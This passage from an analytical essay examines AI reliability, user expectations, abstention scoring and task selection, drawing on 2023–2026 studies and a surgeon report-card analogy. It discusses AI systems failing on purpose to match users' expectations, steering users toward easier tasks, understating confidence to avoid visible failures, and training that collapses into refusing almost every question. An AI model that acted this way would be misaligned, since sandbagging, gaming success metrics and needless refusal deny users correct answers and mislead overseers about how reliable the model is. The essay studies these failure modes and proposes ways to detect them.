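Updates to models much newer than the small classifiers of 2019 have the same problem. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive language models grade how well a passage answers a search query. They kept the instructions fixed and compared the grades with human ones. The share of grades that went from right to wrong was 2.3 percent between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, and 28 percent between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini.

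The 28 percent must be a share of all grades, not of the older model's right grades as Yu and colleagues describe it, because the share of right grades fell by 20 to 22 percentage points. On that reading, compatibility was about 0.95 for the Gemini update and about 0.5 for the GPT update. With a different set of instructions, the same GPT update changed 11.5 percent of grades from right to wrong while overall accuracy rose, so the newer model was not simply worse at the task.

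Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five updates to open models released between 2023 and 2025. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, but also broke between 17 and 40 previously working solutions on one set of programming problems. They tried to use the models' confidence and differences between versions to predict which answers would break, but no single signal worked for every task and update. In three trials they sent the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model, and only one trial showed a clear net gain. Users have little chance of guessing where a model's new errors are if developers with full access to it struggle to find them.

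Neither experiment included users, so it is unclear how much these lost answers would hurt a team. People who check every answer anyway might hardly notice the loss.

### How people guess what a model can do

Users also form expectations about tasks they have never tried. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this process the human generalization function. They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. A model trained on the data predicted that people would change their estimate 46 percent of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32 percent of the time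 after seeing a right one.

A more capable model can mislead people about what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the second may conclude that it can do all mathematics, and then rely on it for questions it gets wrong.

Vafa and colleagues used their estimates of people's beliefs to compare eight models. If b is the belief that an answer will be right and Y is 1 or 0 as before, each question contributes

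Y·b + α(1 − Y)(1 − b)

and they divide the total by its highest possible value. The weight α stands for how much a wrong answer matters, and a person with that weight relies on the model when b is at least α/(1 + α). With a threshold of 50 percent, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. With a threshold of 99 percent it had the worst, 0.379, although the best was only 0.392.

That reversal is weaker evidence against capable models than it may seem. At the 99 percent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out wrong, and hardly at all on how many there were. GPT-4's mistakes were slightly harder to foresee, but its users might still have seen fewer of them. The score also has the familiar flaw of giving a perfect 1 to a model that is always wrong and that everyone expects to be wrong.

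Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, but newer work covers parts of the question. *The Shared Word* (2026) finds that models usually do better on Dutch word puzzles that people also find easier. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzle items that all three human judgments missed. A developer who made this model fail wherever people find a puzzle hard would lose about 31 right answers.

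Human intuition is still useful in some fields. In *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, people's ratings of difficulty tracked the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. People did worse in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), where they expected simple tasks to take 43.3 seconds with AI help, but the tasks actually took 86.2 seconds. They were more accurate about working alone, predicting 99 seconds when the tasks took 93.7.

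Part of the difficulty may be that people picture an AI as too uniform or too human. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence against it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to other people's choices than to the model's. A designer should try to correct these beliefs, since a system that matched them would have to give up abilities that people lack.

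### What surprises do to later trust

Surprising users does harm of its own. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a stated confidence. People judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result. For one group, the confidence was informative throughout. After the first ten questions, a second group saw five wrong answers with high confidence, and a third saw five right answers with low confidence.

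The five confidently wrong answers caused a lasting drop in trust. People who saw them bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the group that had no such surprises, and judged 78 percent of answers correctly, compared with 89 percent. After the surprises, they earned 4.0 cents per question, while the other group earned 5.2 cents. Unexpectedly right answers lowered trust less, but earnings still fell to 4.2 cents per question.

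This last figure does not show that a system should fail where people expect it to, because the game paid people for predicting the AI, whether or not its answers were useful. Someone who correctly bet that an answer was wrong earned as much as someone who correctly bet that it was right, so everyone would soon have won the maximum with an AI that was always wrong. Outside the game, a right answer is useful even when users don't expect it. In addition, the surprises came from misleading statements of confidence, which a designer can correct without changing any answers.

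Distrust also spread to other types of question. When the confidently wrong answers were only about mathematics or only about trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that type of question and 0.5 cents on the other. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect among people supervising four simulated drones. One drone was right 70 percent of the time and the other three were always right. Even people who knew which drone was faulty checked the perfect ones more often than they did when all four were perfect.

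A conforming system's failures could therefore also lower results on other tasks. If its failures on the 75 tasks made users stop delegating the other 25 as well, the joint result would fall from 71.25 right answers to 65.

### Proposals in which both sides adapt

De Visser and colleagues want people and machines to "continuously adapt to one another" in their beliefs, attitudes and behaviour, to optimise both trust and team performance. But their two corrections both act on the person. The machine dampens expectations when trust is too high and repairs trust when it is too low. De Visser and colleagues do not prohibit the machine from lowering its reliability. Doing so would usually conflict with the aim of good team performance, but not on tasks for which users never rely on the machine.

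Liebherr and colleagues let the system adapt its explanations to the user's trust. It should show its trustworthiness more openly when trust is low, and can explain less as trust grows and the user gives up some control. If developers find a shortcoming, they repair or retrain the system. All the deliberate changes to trustworthiness that Liebherr and colleagues describe are improvements, but they don't say that changes must be improvements. Explaining less as trust rises is also risky, because a user who trusts the system too much would get less of the information that could correct that excess trust.

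Both proposals need an explicit limit on changes to reliability. Banning every reduction would be too strict, since almost any update makes some answers worse. A limit on the joint result might work better.

### Comparing a changed system with a corrected belief

A simple rule would let a developer rearrange a system's reliability to fit users' expectations only if users and the system together then perform at least as well as they could if the developer corrected those expectations instead. The comparison has to count only the users who actually change their minds, not everyone who receives an explanation.

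Take users who know that the current system is right on 90 percent of easy tasks and 50 percent of hard ones. The developer can release either of two new versions:

| | Right on easy tasks | Right on hard tasks | Joint result if users know | Joint result if users don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar version | 94% | 50% | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| More accurate version | 70% | 94% | 82 | 67.5 |

The more accurate version gets 82 percent of tasks right on its own, ten points more than the familiar one. Users who learn about the change delegate everything, while the rest keep doing the hard tasks themselves and delegate the easy ones, on which the new version is worse than the familiar one. If a share p of users learn about the change, the joint result is 67.5 + 14.5p percent, which matches the joint result with the familiar version only when p reaches about 83 percent.

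In Li and colleagues' experiment with city photographs, 74 percent of the people who had help recognised the AI's overconfidence. If the same share understood this update and acted on it, the more accurate version would produce 78.2 right answers, and the rule would permit keeping the familiar version. If 90 percent did, the more accurate version would produce 80.6 right answers, and the rule would forbid keeping the familiar version.

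The answer also depends on how long a version stays in use. If all users take 100 tasks to learn the new pattern, the more accurate version falls 12 right answers behind, then gains 2.5 on every further 100 tasks, so it catches up after about 580 tasks. Users may not get that long, since Google released Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash within three and a half months of 2026. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that people relearn more slowly when they cannot see how an update changed a system's reasoning. Explaining the new errors clearly could therefore help the more accurate version catch up sooner.

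If the conforming system deliberately fails on the 75 distrusted tasks, the joint result stays at 71.25. If it did its best and corrected the users' beliefs, the result would rise to 71.25 + 6.25p, where p is the share of users who learn, or to 77.5 if everyone learned. Even if only one user in ten learned, the result would be about 71.9, so the rule forbids the deliberate failures.

The rule has a gap when nobody learns. Both policies then give 71.25, so a rule that requires only an equal result would let the system fail on purpose. A designer can close the gap by allowing a system to give up right answers only if doing so makes the joint result strictly better. The system would then have to keep trying on the 75 tasks, and users could discover its successes.

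The system should also not be the one to estimate p, because a planner could justify almost any rearrangement by estimating that explanations will fail. The developer could instead give the more accurate version to a randomly chosen group of users, show them examples of its new errors, and compare their results over several hundred tasks with those of users who have the familiar version. Only telling users that the model has changed would be a poor test. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites evidence that such notices can help restore trust after a failure, but also that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse.

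## When is directing users to easier tasks a failure?

A system can also meet users' expectations by choosing which tasks it answers. Most objectives don't penalise this because they average a score over the tasks that reach the system. That average rises whenever the system avoids a task that would have scored below it, however useful the answer would have been.

In the 100-task example, steering in this way raises the reward for accuracy and honest confidence (with k = 1) from 0.53 to 0.81. A developer can undo the gain by dividing the total reward by all 100 tasks that users brought and giving no credit for the 50 that the system turned away. The score is then 0.81 × 50/100 = 0.405, below the 0.53 for informative trust.

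But this rule also penalizes honest warnings that work. If users who do better alone on the hard tasks learn to do those tasks themselves, the system also scores 0.405, even though more tasks are done correctly. To tell good advice from evasion, the developer needs to know what happened to the tasks the system didn't do.

### Who does the hard tasks instead

Suppose whoever takes over a hard task gets it right with probability v. At k = 1, a system with reliability r scores r² on average for an honest attempt, so a developer can give it v² for a task it sends elsewhere. The system then gains by sending a task away only when whoever takes it over is more likely than the system to get it right.

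| Who does the 50 hard tasks | Right in total | Score per task brought |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 | 0.405 |
| The user, right 40% of the time | 65 | 0.485 |
| The system, right 50% of the time | 70 | 0.53 |
| The user, right 65% of the time | 77.5 | 0.616 |
| A specialist, right 90% of the time | 90 | 0.81 |

Steering users to easier tasks is a failure in the first two rows and good advice in the last two. The developer has to credit the user with v², not v. If a user who succeeds 65 percent of the time were credited with 0.65, the system would gain by turning away every task where its reliability was below about 0.81, including many that it does better than the user.

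*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a simpler version of this idea to train language models that can stop partway through an answer. Stopping earns a fixed reward between 0 and 1, which represents the value of the fallback, such as passing the question on. A fixed reward can't suit every user, because declining does little harm to someone who can ask a specialist nearby but may leave someone with nobody else to ask without any help. The developer should also subtract the cost of the specialist's time from the reward.

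The system often won't know which kind of user it has, which is a good reason to state its reliability and let users decide. They usually know more about their alternatives than it does. Redirection is easier to defend when users ignore warnings, or when a mistake would be dangerous and better help is readily available.

### Looking reliable by declining

Researchers call it selective answering when a system answers some questions and openly declines others. They describe the result with two numbers:

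coverage = answers given / questions asked

risk = wrong answers / answers given

On the 100 tasks, a system that answers everything has 100 percent coverage and 30 percent risk. If it answers only the easy tasks, coverage falls to 50 percent and risk to 10 percent. Neither number means much without the other, because a system can nearly always lower its risk by answering fewer tasks.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses coverage at a chosen risk, the largest share of questions a system can answer while keeping its error rate within a limit. The system answers only when its confidence exceeds a cut-off. With a limit of 10 percent, a system that states 0.9 on the easy half of its tasks and 0.5 on the hard half reaches 50 percent coverage. A system that states 0.7 on every task reaches zero, because no cut-off can separate its good answers from its bad ones.

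The same work turns this measure into a training reward. The method finds the cut-off that currently gives the most coverage, then rewards right answers above it and wrong answers below it. Like a pure Brier reward, this one needs added credit for right answers to keep the model from failing on purpose.

Two OpenAI models show how much declining can change a system's apparent reliability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

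| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to always answer | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |
| o4-mini, told to always answer | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% |

GPT-5-mini looked twice as reliable as o4-mini because it declined to answer some questions, although the two models had about the same knowledge. In this case declining mostly helped the user, since it cut wrong answers by about 56 percentage points and right answers by only 6. If the model had attempted the same questions when told to answer, it would have got only about one in eleven of the declined ones right, and almost any fallback would do better.

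Coverage counts only the questions users ask, so a system that gradually teaches people not to bring hard questions can keep its coverage at 100 percent. If it openly declined those questions instead, its refusals would leave a record.

### Rewards for declining

Most tests of language models also give no credit for a declined question. Kalai and colleagues argue that this teaches models to guess rather than say "I don't know", since a guess might earn a point. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little.

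They propose turning test questions into the threshold quiz described earlier and stating the scoring in each question. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns t, the threshold. In February 2026 they tried this on four leading models of the time, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The models generally declined more often as t rose, but not often enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

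The scoring also affected whether caution looked worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this method lowered plain accuracy from 49 to 42 percent. But when wrong answers carried a stated penalty of 1 point and declining carried none, the same method raised the average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

Smaller open models seem to respond more to the prompt's wording than to the confidence threshold, t. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the share, but it fell by less than one percentage point. Even when told the probability that an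 answer was right, the models hardly compared it with the threshold. A high rate of declining is therefore weak evidence that a system declines the right questions.

Training models to decline is harder than the scoring rule suggests. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), separate models earned 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but each had a different reward for declining. The model that earned −1 for declining answered nearly everything. With a reward of −0.9, a model should decline only if its chance of being right is below 5 percent, but the share of questions answered dropped abruptly. Raising the reward further, up to 0, made little difference.

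Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for how training can end in refusing everything in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Let p be the model's probability of answering a question. When answering and declining are separate actions, the training signal for choosing between them is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 250 times weaker at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5. Training usually also includes a force that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but that force shrinks by the same factor. If answering everything loses points on average, the model learns to answer all questions less often, including those it knows. Once p is close to zero, almost nothing in training raises it again. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training chart appears to show progress.

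The same collapse occurred in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a mix of questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. On 500 questions the model knew well, its median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it still got 94 to 97 percent right. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented the collapse. In a single run, a larger model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

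How training compares responses can also change the threshold for answering. A common method samples a group of responses to the same question and rescales their rewards. If nearly all of them decline, a lone wrong answer gets the same signal whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The model therefore learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above one half, even if the penalty is 4.5 points and it should answer only above 82 percent.

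With rewards of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, answering earns more than declining on average whenever the model's chance of being right is above one half. *TIAR* (2026) instead lowers the reward for declining as questions get easier for the model, from 1 when all its attempts at a question fail to −1 when they all succeed. This penalizes the model for declining questions it can answer. If the reward falls linearly, as 1 − 2p, where p is here the share of successful attempts, the threshold stays at one half and the gap in expected reward between answering and declining doubles.

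Che and colleagues recommend removing the option to decline during training. Their model answers every question and reports a confidence, and the developer applies a cut-off only after training. In the smaller model, coverage rose from 47 to about 80 percent and accuracy from 43 to 69 percent. They read the confidence from the model's internal state, so confidence stated in words may not work as well. They also conclude that being right must count for more than the Brier score, which is the same as setting k below 1. The method also helps developers worried about steering, because the system attempts every training question and they can check how many right answers a given cut-off would discard.

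### Rejection hides failures

A system may also benefit when users turn it down. Arghal and colleagues used the Confidence Game to study agents that earn a fee for each delegated task. In this game, the user must delegate a task to see whether the agent succeeds, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by reporting low confidence and getting rejected.

The game has two rounds. The user can always do a task herself, for a net gain of 0.50. If she delegates, her average net gain is 0.75 when the task is easy for the agent, which then succeeds 85 percent of the time, and 0.05 when it is hard, with a success rate of 15 percent. The agent earns a fee of 0.10 whenever she delegates. Suppose the agent has a hard task, and one visible failure would cost it the next fee. Claiming high confidence earns the present fee but has an 85 percent chance of losing the later one, so the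 agent benefits from the claim only if the present fee carries more than about 46 percent of the total weight. Otherwise, it does better by reporting low confidence, which can also make it look honest.

A user should want a hard task to be rejected, but she then learns about the agent only from the tasks she delegated. If she has seen only the easy ones among the 100 tasks, she will have watched the agent succeed 90 percent of the time without learning how it does on the rest. In theory, an agent may also hide tasks it could do well, but only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest.

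The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-120b, mostly put its reputation at risk, claiming high confidence on 56 percent of its likely failures. Reputation had some influence, because the model overclaimed 12 to 16 percentage points more often once the present fee passed the 46 percent mark. But these results are poor evidence that AI systems won't steer users to easier tasks, because the model's fee did not depend on success. That gave it a reason to attract hard tasks, which a system rewarded for its success rate has a reason to avoid.

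### Surgeons judged by their death rates

Surgeons in two American states have worked under that second incentive. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass operations in December 1990, and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The figures took account of how ill the patients were, but a surgeon could still hope to lower their own death rate by operating on healthier people.

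In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared elderly patients in these states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. If they had looked only at people who had the operation, they could have mistaken easier patients for better surgery. They therefore also followed everyone who entered hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had the operation, because surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack. They measured earlier illness by how much hospital care each patient had needed in the previous year.

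After the report cards took effect, illness before surgery fell by about 4 to 5 percent among bypass patients relative to other states, but did not fall among heart-attack patients. Deaths within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies of New York had found similar figures and concluded that care was improving. But among heart-attack patients who had also been in hospital the year before, the rate of return with heart failure rose by about two percentage points from a base of 9.4 percent. Their death rate rose by 0.8 percentage points under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, but did not clearly rise under another. Healthier patients had more operations and gained little from them. Steering users to easier tasks follows the same pattern, with results improving among the cases that get through while the whole group does worse.

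Some of the redirection was probably good advice. Bypass patients admitted to ordinary hospitals were 11 to 17 percent healthier than before, depending on the measure, while those admitted to teaching hospitals were about as ill as before. Teaching hospitals also received sicker heart-attack patients, who may have benefited if those hospitals are better at difficult cases. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the harm outweighed such gains, at least in the first few years.

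That conclusion is reliable only if nothing else changed in New York and Pennsylvania at the same time. When the two states were compared with only three nearby states, the shift towards healthier patients still appeared, but the estimated rise in hospital spending became too uncertain to rely on. Surveys of doctors have produced conflicting results. In one, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they now accepted only healthier candidates, but others found little effect on decisions. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (Healthcare Economist, 2012) reports that later work by Chen and Meinecke found both patient selection and better care when report cards were public. Patient selection therefore seems better established than net harm.

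### Adjusting for difficulty

The usual remedy is to compare a system's results with what an average system would achieve on the same cases. If average systems also get 90 percent of easy tasks and 50 percent of hard ones right, steering users to easy tasks doesn't improve a system's result in this comparison, because the developer already expects 90 percent on those tasks.

New York's figures were already adjusted for how ill patients were, but Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why this may not be enough. Doctors know things about a patient that the records leave out. Weaker surgeons gain most from avoiding very ill patients, because skill makes the most difference to those patients' outcomes. The adjustment is also imprecise, so a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, which gives surgeons a reason to avoid risky patients even if the adjustment is right on average.

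An AI system may have the first advantage as well. Suppose the 50 hard tasks look alike to the developer, but the system can tell that it has a 70 percent chance on 25 of them and a 30 percent chance on the others. If it turns away the second group, it gets 62.5 of the remaining 75 tasks right, or 83 percent. The developer expects 77 percent, assuming the 25 remaining hard tasks are typical, so the system appears six or seven points better than expected without being any more capable.

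Counting every case, treated or not, avoids this problem. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness instead of by operation, so a hospital could not improve its figures by refusing to operate on a patient it had admitted. Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign of patient selection in those states, and heart-failure rates among heart-attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to other states. This is weak support, because these report cards used less detailed records and may have had little influence.

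The surgeons' records and the Confidence Game show why a system might select its tasks, but neither is direct evidence that an AI product on the market steers its users. A developer could test for this much as Dranove and colleagues did, by listing the tasks people have before they open the product. The developer would randomly assign people to the ordinary version or to one that never redirects anyone, then compare how many of the listed tasks each group completed correctly, with or without the product's help. If the ordinary version has a better success rate on the tasks it answers but its users complete fewer of their listed tasks correctly, it is steering them badly.
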